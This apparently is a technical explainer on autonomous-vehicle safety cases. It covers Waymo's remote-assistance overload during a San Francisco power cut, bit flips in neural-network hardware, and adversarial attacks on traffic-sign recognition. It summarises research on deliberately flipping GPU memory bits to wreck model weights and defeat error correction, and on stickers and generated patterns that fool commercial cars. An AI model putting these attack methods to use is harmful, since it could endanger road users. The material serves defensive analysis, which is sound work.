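| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA's) account of a city hearing, reports that people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. It also gives the 1,593 stops as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which cannot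 be right because only 829 cars were in the area.

The count of stops only roughly measures the overload. It includes stops in ordinary congestion, as Waymo points out, and omits waits of less than two minutes. At the hearing on March 2, 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. In January it had claimed that the number of stops was a trade secret, but it published the number three weeks later.

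### When stopping is a safe response

A car that enters a junction at the wrong moment when the traffic lights are out can cause a serious crash, so it makes sense for a single car to wait for confirmation. Whether waiting is safe depends on where the car waits, for how long, and how many others are doing the same. A cautious driver might need twenty seconds at the stop line, but a car that waits for twenty minutes in the only open lane can prevent an ambulance from reaching a patient.

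The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58 per cent more than its daily average. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Stopped cars blocked city buses in seven reported incidents, delaying one bus by 41 minutes.

At the January hearing, before it had finished reviewing its logs, Waymo described the stops in front of emergency vehicles as few and short. The ambulance's 40 minutes do not fit that description. But the city concedes that it cannot use its records to fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. It identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes its staff were too busy to record many others.

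A safety case that relies on stopping therefore has to specify where the car may stop and for how long. Pulling over to the kerb is usually safer than stopping in a junction, and Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park after it suspended the service. But a car needs a free space and a passable road to do this, and both are harder to find in gridlock.

### How a queue gets out of control

Queueing theory explains why the cars could cope for five hours before the delays grew. Let λ be the number of requests per minute, c the number of staff and m the average number of minutes that one request takes. The staff can answer c/m requests per minute. The queue is stable only if:

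λ < c/m

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 people are on duty and each request takes an average of two minutes, so together they can answer 10 requests a minute. The average waits come from the Erlang C formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution.

| Requests per minute | Staff time needed | Average wait before someone responds |
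|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.4 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 33 seconds |
| 9.8 | 98% | 4.5 minutes |
| 15 | 150% | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

Going from 6 requests a minute to 9 adds half a minute of waiting, and going from 9 to 9.8 adds another four minutes. Response times on a normal day are therefore a poor guide to response times in a surge. At 15 requests a minute, five more arrive every minute than the staff can answer. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 30 minutes to reach the front of the queue. In a real fleet, the queue cannot exceed the number of cars, since a waiting car sends no new requests, but by the time the queue nears that limit, much of the fleet is stopped in the road.

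The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests drop back to 6 a minute after that hour, the staff clear only four more a minute than arrive, so they need 75 minutes to catch up. A lag like this may help explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended the service, although cars were also still crossing dark junctions on their way back to the depots.

Handling times can rise at the same time. If congestion doubles them to four minutes, the 20 people can answer only five requests a minute, which is too few even for the normal load. Stanford CIS noted in a commentary on the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

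### What Waymo changed

An operator can stabilise the queue by adding staff or by having the cars send fewer requests. Suppose the cars in the example reach 50 dark signals a minute and request help at 30 per cent of them, which produces the 15 requests a minute. Lowering that share to 12 per cent brings the load back to 6 a minute. Achieving the same staff utilisation by hiring would require 50 people instead of 20.

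Waymo mainly took the second route. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can act sooner. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also increased training for hotline staff and created a system for prioritizing problems.

Cutting the number of confirmation requests that cars send also removes checks by remote staff. To justify the change, a safety case would need to show how often staff had told a car to wait, and how often they had been right to do so. If they almost always said yes, the confirmations added delay and little safety. Waymo's account of the outage to the CPUC does not include these figures.

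### Evidence that the fallback stays available

A safety case that claims remote assistance will remain available needs a capacity test at the highest load the fleet could produce. The test should use actual weekend staffing and the handling times of congested streets, and it should report the longest waits as well as the average. Its result becomes outdated as the fleet grows. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). About a year later it had more than 4,000, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

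The operator also needs a common-cause analysis of the whole fleet. For every event that could affect many cars at once, such as a flood, an earthquake or a faulty map update, it must work out the effect on requests, handling times, staff, roads and depots. On December 20 one fire knocked out traffic signals, slowed traffic, cut power at Waymo's facilities and led to about 40 per cent more calls to emergency dispatchers. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its hotline, so people phoning to have a stuck car moved were held up by the same surge that had left it stuck.

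Finally, the link to the staff can fail. This in effect sets c to zero, so every request waits until the link returns. LightSource reported industry speculation that poor mobile service had hindered remote help during the outage, but Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests. The safety case has to state what a car does when no answer comes. It could wait a set time and then cross by itself, as at any four-way stop, or it could leave the junction and park. Engineers can test either behaviour by fault injection, cutting the link to cars in a simulator or on a closed track and recording where the cars end up.

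### The rules of 2026 and the dispute over them

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the vehicles, adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official notice, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The regulations also set licensing and training standards for remote staff. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the first draft opened for comment in April 2025, before the power cut, so the regulations were not a reaction to it.

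A state law signed on September 30, 2026 comes closer to addressing the queueing problem. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. In a fleet-wide emergency, a company must notify the local authorities and, where appropriate, send technicians to cars it cannot recover remotely. The law takes effect on July 1, 2028.

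It has two gaps. The company sets the maximum from its own hazard analysis and capacity planning, so the figure would be too low if the analysis overlooked a city-wide power cut. The company also does not have to respond immediately when a wider telecommunications failure outside its control cuts off the cars, and an earthquake could easily cause such a failure.

Earlier drafts of the bill required one remote worker for every three cars, then one for every five, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised the bill for imposing arbitrary mandates instead of performance requirements. The queueing example supports that criticism as it applies to the ratio. Whether 20 people are enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes, which the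 number of cars does not determine.

The CPUC has moved more slowly. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) is a commissioner's proposal and has no legal force until the commission votes for it. It covers permits, exemptions, operating domains and airports, but has no section on power cuts or remote staffing.

Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for it to address, because the cars had recognised inactive signals in the vast majority of cases and the company had already identified improvements. Philip Koopman, the engineer behind UL 4600, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. He also argued, in the Cyprus Mail article, that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator,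 called for backup remote operations. San Francisco wants companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test the plans in joint exercises with the city.

At the January hearing, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted that any company could keep enough remote operators ready for an unexpected disaster. He is probably right about a fleet whose cars need an operator's answer at every unusual junction. This is a reason to design cars that can get out of the way without an operator's help.

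Waymo's improvements are specific to power cuts, and the next city-wide problem was flooding. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in November 2026 several of the company's cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and that the company paused its service in the city. Before the next storms, Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on November 23, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Taking the cars off the road in advance avoids the queue, but this is possible only when the problem is forecast, which an earthquake would not be.

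## Bit flips in the chips that run neural networks

A neural network can give a wrong answer even when the camera works and the scene is familiar, because one bit in the chip has changed from 0 to 1. Most such flips have no visible effect, but one in the wrong position can make the whole network useless. An error of this kind that occurs without an error signal is called silent data corruption.

### How one bit can multiply a weight by 65,536

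A network's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Many chips store each weight in 16 bits, in a format called FP16 that works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent e, and ten hold the fraction m:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Take the weight 0.046875, which is 1.5 × 2⁻⁵. Its exponent field e is 10, or 01010 in binary, and m is 512. One flipped bit changes the weight as follows:

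| Flipped bit | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.046906 | 0.07% larger |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.03125 | A third smaller |
| Sign | −0.046875 | Sign reversed |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.09375 | Doubled |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.000183 | Divided by 256 |
| Highest exponent bit | 3,072 | Multiplied by 65,536 |

If we number the exponent bits from zero, bit p contributes 2^p to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^(2^p), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by the same factor. The highest exponent bit in FP16 is bit 4, which gives a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, and most weights in a typical trained network lie in that range.

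A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. If one weight is 3,072 and the others are around 0.05, its product dominates the sum, and later layers receive a number far outside the range that occurred in training. A change of 0.07 per cent in one weight has almost no effect on the sum.

Bit flips can do more damage in other formats. BF16, also common in AI chips, has eight exponent bits, and a single flip can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026, *RangeGuard*). Ko, Yeon and colleagues also flipped random bits in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. When they flipped only the highest exponent bits, with an average of 1.5 flips per trial, its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing in 10 of 100 trials. Flips in the sign or fraction had no significant effect until about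 one bit in 100,000 was wrong.

### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

Radiation or electrical noise can cause a transient fault, which happens once and leaves the chip undamaged. An intermittent fault comes back under certain conditions, such as high temperature or heavy load. A permanent fault comes from a manufacturing defect or wear and lasts until someone replaces the part.

A particle strike is momentary, but if it flips a bit in a stored weight, the weight stays wrong for every image until the system reloads it. A flip in an activation, an intermediate value that the network computes for one image, normally affects only that image.

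Unlike faults in memory, faults in logic, the circuits that calculate and schedule the work, leave the stored numbers correct but make the calculation go wrong. A permanent fault in one multiplier can corrupt results thousands of times a second, but only in calculations that use that multiplier.

The best public figures on how often silent data corruption occurs come from training large language models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites six incidents that Meta reported in a 54-day run on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). That is about one known incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, excluding any corruption that nobody noticed. Not every corruption is dangerous, and conditions in a data centre differ from those in a car, but this rate is close enough to the IEC 61508 limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million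 hours that a developer cannot dismiss silent corruption as too rare to matter.

### One deliberate flip

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that an attacker can deliberately flip bits in a GPU's memory. A program on a shared GPU changed another program's data, which it had no permission to write to. The GPU was an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with its error-correcting memory switched off. The researchers produced eight flips across the four memory banks they tested and used four of them against five image-recognition models with FP16 weights.

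Two of the four flips hit the highest exponent bit of a weight. One reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image model, from 80.26 to 0.08 per cent, and the other reduced it to 0.02 per cent. The test has 1,000 categories, so guessing would score about 0.1 per cent. The remaining two flips hit fraction bits, and neither reduced any model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

The figure of 0.08 per cent is the worst result of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, so it does not describe an average flip. But with the same flip, the five models had on average lost 20 per cent of their original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99 per cent after only eight.

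The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen in a cloud service but would be unusual in a car. The researchers found no flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080. Models with 32-bit weights suffered no serious damage, because none of the eight flips fell on a weight's highest exponent bit. The researchers expected a longer search to find one that did.

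### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits that the memory controller computes from the data. When the controller reads the data back, it repeats the computation and compares the result with the stored check bits. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of differences shows which one, and the controller flips it back. The usual code corrects any single flip in a block and detects any two, but cannot locate the two.

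GPU memories typically have 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, an overhead of 6.25 per cent. Lin and colleagues report that this protection takes up 6.5 per cent of the memory on the A6000, and they measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 per cent in machine-learning programs. They also report that systems leave it off by default.

The guarantee does not cover three or more flips in a block. According to Ko and colleagues, 16 check bits can produce 65,536 different patterns, of which 272 indicate a single flip, one for each data bit and check bit. If a larger error produces one of these 272 patterns, the controller "corrects" a bit that was right and reports no problem. An error with a random pattern has a 272 in 65,536 chance of doing this, or about 0.4 per cent, so the code detects about 99.6 per cent of such errors.

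That calculation does not apply to every card or to deliberate attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred in *GPUThor* that the A6000 uses shorter codes, with 8 check bits for each 128 bits of data. Eight check bits can produce only 256 patterns, and more than half of them are reserved for single flips, so a large error can much more easily match one of those patterns and be reported as corrected.

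The same paper reports a much stronger attack than GPUHammer. With error correction off, four NVIDIA models showed between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The researchers found 387 pairs of flips and two triples that fell within 16 bytes of each other, close enough to defeat error correction. They then attacked the A6000 with error correction on. Error correction detected 94 errors that it could not correct, and one triple flip went undetected. The researchers also took control of the host computer despite error correction. They found no flips on the GPUs they tested with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer GPUs with GDDR6.

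OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, noted in a security notice that error correction had stopped the earlier GPU attacks. NVIDIA has since updated its guidance.

Each of the 94 detected errors stopped every program on the GPU until a reset, and under attack these errors occurred about once an hour. Programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each detection and could use the corrupted data. A driving computer that sends 100 control commands a second could therefore send one more command before the GPU stopped. The safety case has to show that a single bad command is harmless and that something else can drive the car during the reset.

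Altenbernd and colleagues point out that even perfect error correction in memory cannot detect errors that arise during computation or on unprotected connections. If a multiplier produces a wrong result, the memory controller computes valid check bits for the wrong number and stores both.

### Restricting values to a normal range

The most destructive flips produce enormous numbers, so a system can look for values that are too large. Chen and colleagues proposed this in Ranger (2021). The developer first records the range of activations in each layer, and in operation the software limits every activation to its layer's range. If a layer's outputs never exceeded 20 during recording and a flipped weight now produces 3,000, the software replaces it with 20. The value is still wrong, but it no longer dominates the others. The method adds roughly two comparisons per activation and needs no special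 hardware.

Range restriction does not detect an error that stays within the range. It would miss most flips in the fraction bits, which rarely matter, but it would also miss any value that a fault has set to zero, because zero is a normal activation in most networks.

RangeGuard applies the idea in the memory controller. It divides the possible values into a small number of ranges, for example 16, and gives each 32-bit value a 4-bit label for its range. The controller computes the usual 16 check bits from the eight labels in a block rather than from the data. When it reads the block, it recalculates the labels. If a flip has moved a value into another range, the controller uses the check bits to recover the original label and replaces the value with a typical one from the original range.

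One of the paper's example maps has the ranges 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and above 8. With this map, the weight of 0.046875 that became 3,072 would come back as 0.5, which is about ten times too large instead of 65,536 times.

This version can repair two badly corrupted 32-bit values in a block, up to 64 flipped bits in total, and it ignores any number of flips that leave a value within its range. When a fault scrambled 32 neighbouring bits, the conventional scheme detected 99.996 per cent of the errors but could correct almost none. In simulation, Llama-3.2-1B with RangeGuard kept its accuracy even with one bit in a million wrong. Ko and colleagues claim that the method needs no additional storage and causes a negligible slowdown, but GPU makers would have to build it into their memory controllers.

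A system with RangeGuard keeps running on an approximate value where conventional memory would report an error. This helps only if the approximation is good enough. The evidence for that is an average benchmark score, which can stay the same while individual answers change. A developer of a pedestrian detector would need to test the substitutions on images of pedestrians, especially those the detector only just recognises.

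### Repeating or duplicating the computation

The most general defence is to compute the result twice and compare the answers. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), detecting an error this way takes twice the computation, and correcting it takes three times, because a third result is needed to decide which of the two is wrong.

Running the network twice on the same circuits detects most transient faults in logic, but a permanent fault can corrupt both runs in the same way. If a weight in memory is wrong, both runs read it and produce the same wrong answer. Two chips with separate memories detect both problems, but they take more space and power and cost more. When their outputs differ, the system also can't tell which chip is wrong, so it needs a fallback or a third chip.

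A checksum takes less computation. Suppose a layer computes two outputs from the inputs 5 and 6. The first output uses the weights 1 and 2, so it is 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17. The second uses the weights 3 and 4, so it is 39. The developer adds up the weights for each input in advance, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6. In operation, the system also computes 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, which must equal 17 + 39. If a fault turns the 17 into 25, the outputs add up to 64 instead of 56, which reveals the error. Because the sums come from the original weights, the check also catches a weight that has changed in memory.

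For a layer with 1,000 outputs, the checksum adds only 0.1 per cent more multiplications, plus the work of adding up the outputs. In practice the overhead is higher, and Altenbernd and colleagues consider it significant in training, given how rare the faults are. The method works for multiplication and addition but does not readily extend to the non-linear steps between layers. Rounding also makes the two sums differ slightly, so the system must accept small differences and will miss small errors. Altenbernd and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to use such checksums on faulty production machines. The attempt mostly failed, probably because the faults lay outside the matrix multiplication units.

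### Checkpoints and watchdogs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that the system can return to after an error. Checkpointing doesn't detect errors by itself, so if corruption goes unnoticed, the system may save the corrupted state as the next checkpoint.

Returning to a checkpoint during training means stopping many GPUs and repeating all the work since the last save. Altenbernd and colleagues found a response that repeats less work, which they tested on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When a detector flags a suspicious update to the weights, the system recomputes only the latest training step. This reduced the damage from the intermittent faults they injected. If a fault were still present during the second attempt, the recomputed step could be wrong too.

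A driving system can reload its weights from a protected copy. Reading 100 megabytes at one gigabyte per second takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres. Reloading repairs a flipped weight but not a broken circuit, and the system cannot take back a command it has already sent.

A watchdog timer adds almost no overhead. If a network normally takes a tenth of a second per image and the watchdog waits twice that long, the car travels 2.8 metres between the start of a hang and the alarm. The watchdog does not detect wrong answers that arrive on time. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, faults led to about 28,000 hangs or detected errors and 25,000 silent corruptions. Even a system that caught every hang and every reported error would have missed 47 per cent of the cases in which a fault had an effect.

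The response to a detected error can also cause harm. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on real embedded computers connected to a simulator and measured how it performed when it lost camera images. With 1 per cent of the images missing, it completed 97 per cent of overtaking manoeuvres. With 10 per cent missing, it completed only 55 per cent, but still completed 94 per cent of the runs in which it followed another vehicle. A system that discards an image after each detected error can therefore tolerate far fewer errors while overtaking than while following. Occasional random flips would cause the loss of far fewer than 10 per cent of images, but an intermittent fault in a hot chip might cause losses near that level.

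### When the injected faults are the wrong ones

Developers usually measure these defences by fault injection. They flip a bit in a weight or activation, run the network, and record whether the answer changes and whether the defence detects the flip. Most experiments flip one bit at a time and treat the flips as independent. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption but does not examine whether it is realistic.

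Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested what errors faults in logic produce in memory. They simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, fixed one connection at a time permanently at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small programs. The tests took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 600 million corrupted values.

Just over half of these values had become zero. Infinities and invalid numbers, which software checks often look for, made up 1 per cent. The remaining 48 per cent were ordinary numbers with flipped bits. Fewer than 40 per cent of these, or less than a fifth of all corrupted values, had only a single flip. One fault also tended to corrupt many values at regular intervals in memory, because GPUs process data in groups. A fault-injection campaign that changes one number in one layer does not reproduce this pattern.

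The coverage of a defence is the share of faults that it catches, and it depends on the mix:

coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Here w is the share of each fault pattern and c is the share of that pattern that the defence catches. The following example rounds the shares from the NVIDIA study and uses invented detection rates for a range check:

| Pattern | Share | Caught | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
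| One flipped bit | 20% | 99% | 19.8% |
| Several flipped bits | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Value set to zero | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 46.8% |

Testing with only single flips would give a coverage figure of 99 per cent when the true figure was 47 per cent, so the share of missed faults would be 53 per cent rather than 1 per cent. In the formula for a tolerance claim, d would fall from 0.99 to 0.47. If the developer had tested only single flips, the evidence would support no more than the first row, about 20 per cent.

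The real difference could be smaller or larger. The NVIDIA figures count corrupted values, so one fault that corrupts a large output counts thousands of times. Many of the flips were in low-order bits and would do little harm to a network. The programs were small arithmetic tests rather than complete networks, and the faults were permanent faults in logic. Injecting single-bit errors may be quite realistic for random flips in memory. Earlier reports found that even in CPUs, 72 to 98 per cent of corruptions were single flips. A safety case should therefore give a separate coverage figure for each source of faults, measured by injecting faults like those the source produces.

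### How many injections are enough

To estimate the share p of injected faults that change the network's answer, with a margin of error E, a developer needs about this many injections:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

The factor z is 2.58 for 99 per cent confidence. With a margin of one percentage point and the least favourable p of 50 per cent, n is about 16,600. Engineers usually want an estimate for every layer and every bit position, so the total grows quickly.

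Bires and colleagues compared fault-injection methods on the activations of ResNet8, a small image network. Testing every fault in the defined set took 9,437,184 injections, and a standard sampling method needed 740,354. Their own method groups values that a bit flip affects similarly and injects more faults where the outcome is harder to predict. It needed 34,934 injections and took 28 minutes instead of more than seven hours. Its estimates stayed within one percentage point of the exhaustive results.

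A margin of one point is useful for finding weak layers, but it cannot distinguish a defence that misses 1 fault in 1,000 from one that misses 1 in 200. For a claim about rare misses, the developer can instead count how many random injections the defence catches in a row. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that it misses at most a share q, the number is:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − q)

| Claimed limit on missed faults | Injections needed without a miss |
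|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 4.6 million |

These numbers apply only to the kind of fault injected and to inputs like those tested. Four million single-bit injections do not show what happens when a fault sets half a layer to zero. Bires and colleagues also count any change in the network's top answer as a failure, whereas a safety case must distinguish dangerous changes, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, from those that rarely matter, such as mistaking a van for a lorry.

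### Why a deliberate fault has no random failure rate

A developer can estimate the rate of harmful random faults by multiplying the overall fault rate r, estimated from the records of many chips, by the share of faults that do harm. If flips strike FP16 weights evenly, only one in 16 hits the highest exponent bit. An attacker can raise those odds. In the GPUHammer experiments, the team knew which memory cells would flip and in which direction, and could keep trying until an important weight was stored in one of those cells.

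Calculations that assume independent faults fail in the same way. If three random flips occur in the A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory, the chance that all three fall in the same 16-byte block, where they could defeat error correction, is about one in 10¹⁹. Lin and colleagues produced three flips in one block within days. An attacker who can reach both chips of a duplicated system could also try to corrupt both.

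The rate of attacks depends on whether someone has a reason and an opportunity to attack. It can be zero for years and then jump when a method becomes public, so past records cannot give a value for r. The safety case has to address the opportunity instead. It can show that no untrusted program can run on the GPU, that the particular chip and memory withstand the best known attacks, and that the system reaches a safe state if the GPU stops. Attackers can also use inputs and training data, which need separate arguments.

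This evidence can become outdated even if the product doesn't change. In 2025, turning on error correction was a good defense against GPUHammer on an A6000. By the end of August 2026 it no longer was, so a safety case that relied on it needed a new argument for the same hardware.

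## Attacks on traffic-sign recognition

An attacker can make a neural network fail without access to the chip that runs it. Traffic-sign recognition is an easy target because anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign or hang a poster beside a public road. Hiding attacks make a car miss a real sign, while fake-sign attacks make it recognise a sign where a person sees only a picture or an advertisement.

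### From faint noise to stickers

Both attacks use adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. A much simplified classifier shows why such inputs exist. It multiplies each value in an image by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and every value changes by 8/255 of the full range, about 3 per cent. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.09. If every change lowers the score, it falls by about 4.8, more than 50 times as much. Testing a model with random noise therefore reveals little about how it will perform under attack.

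Changes this faint rarely survive printing, distance and varying light, so physical attacks usually rely on visible patterns that people ignore. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier misread it as a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the video images taken from a moving car. The classifier was a laboratory model that received images already cropped to the sign, and it did not control a vehicle.

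A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, but much of the research has stayed in the laboratory. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for instance, tested its attack by photographing signs printed on A4 paper, some from half a metre away.

### Hiding signs from four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested three published hiding attacks on four commercial cars. The attacks had succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time on average in the original papers. On the cars, they succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations, or 6.67 per cent.

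The researchers found a possible reason in three of the four cars. Once such a car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past, even if the model misses it in later images. A hiding attack must then work on every image, while a fake sign needs to fool the model only once. Let a be the chance that the attack works on a single image, and n the number of images in which the sign is visible. If the images are independent:

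hiding succeeds with probability aⁿ

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

For ten images, this gives:

| Success on one image | Hiding a sign from a car with memory | Showing it a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

A sticker that works on one real image will probably work on the next, so the images are not independent. This makes hiding a sign easier, and faking one harder, than the table's figures imply. Memory still makes hiding harder and faking easier than they would be without it.

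Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate, because the only car that an attack fooled had this memory, and the car without it resisted every attack. The makers' models, cameras and image processing presumably differ too, and outsiders cannot inspect them.

The tests were also small. The team drove each combination three times, at 5 miles an hour, on a rooftop. An attack that failed all three times could still have a success rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The low speed probably favoured the cars too. A camera that takes ten images a second records about 90 over 20 metres at that speed, but only 14 at 50 kilometres an hour, so a hiding attack has far fewer images to defeat at normal speed.

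### Showing fake signs to two others

The results for fake signs are much worse. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make patterns that resemble street art or logos. They drove two commercial cars past the patterns, ten times for each scenario, and cleared the cars' sign memory between runs. In 97 per cent of the runs, the car displayed a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour or a warning about children crossing. Only 21 per cent of 121 people surveyed thought the patterns contained a real sign.

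A car that displays a fake sign on its dashboard may not brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made a self-driving car stop in all ten runs and older attacks never did. The main difference was range. In outdoor tests, a detector recognised the new pattern from 30 metres away but an older one only from about 15. In the simulator, that shorter range left the car too little time to react.

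Once the model is part of a car, a success rate measured on the model alone can therefore overstate the danger of hiding attacks, because memory fills gaps in detection, and understate the danger of fake signs, because memory preserves a single mistake. It also doesn't measure whether the car recognises the pattern early enough to act on it. Testing the whole architecture measures these effects, but a pass may depend on a feature that nobody designed as a defence. If a maker later shortened the memory to make the display more responsive, the old test results would no longer apply.

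### What a certificate guarantees

Testing can show only that particular attacks fail. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee against all changes up to a certain size. A classifier f is certifiably robust at an input x with radius r if:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Here δ is the change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its size. Many certificates use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. *RRISE* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker found the change. The guarantee is only that the model's answer won't change, and that answer may be wrong, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) defines certified accuracy at radius r as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius greater than r.

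Randomised smoothing produces such a radius for almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. If p is a cautious lower estimate of that answer's share, and more than half, the radius is:

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An attacker who changes the input by a distance d moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so the top answer's share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than r. With σ at 0.5, a share of 90 per cent gives a radius r of 0.64, and 99 per cent gives 1.16.

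Estimating p requires many copies. With 100 copies and 99.9 per cent confidence, the radius cannot exceed 1.5σ, even if every copy is classified the same way. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 3.8σ. *RRISE* reports that certifying 50,000 photographs takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per photograph. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.5 kilometres in that time.

To save computation, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the noisy runs with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network. They report higher certified accuracy and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They argue that their certificates remain valid, but the samples come from the approximation rather than the network itself. A safety case using this method would need to bound the difference between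 the two.

Another approach limits how quickly the network's scores can change as its input changes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines the margin m as the gap between the two highest scores. If an input change of size d can alter the gap between any two scores by at most L × d, the answer cannot change within a radius of m/L. Computing this radius takes a single run of the network. Nearly all standard networks have some finite L, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), but the developer must know L and keep it low enough to give a useful radius. With a margin of 2, an L of 1 gives a radius of 2, while an L of 1,000 gives only 0.002.

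### Current figures

In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used smoothing to certify 71 per cent accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks with a limited L had long done badly on such photographs. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) enlarged these networks to one to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt* and report a gain in certified accuracy of up to 8 per cent at radius 1 over earlier networks of the same type.

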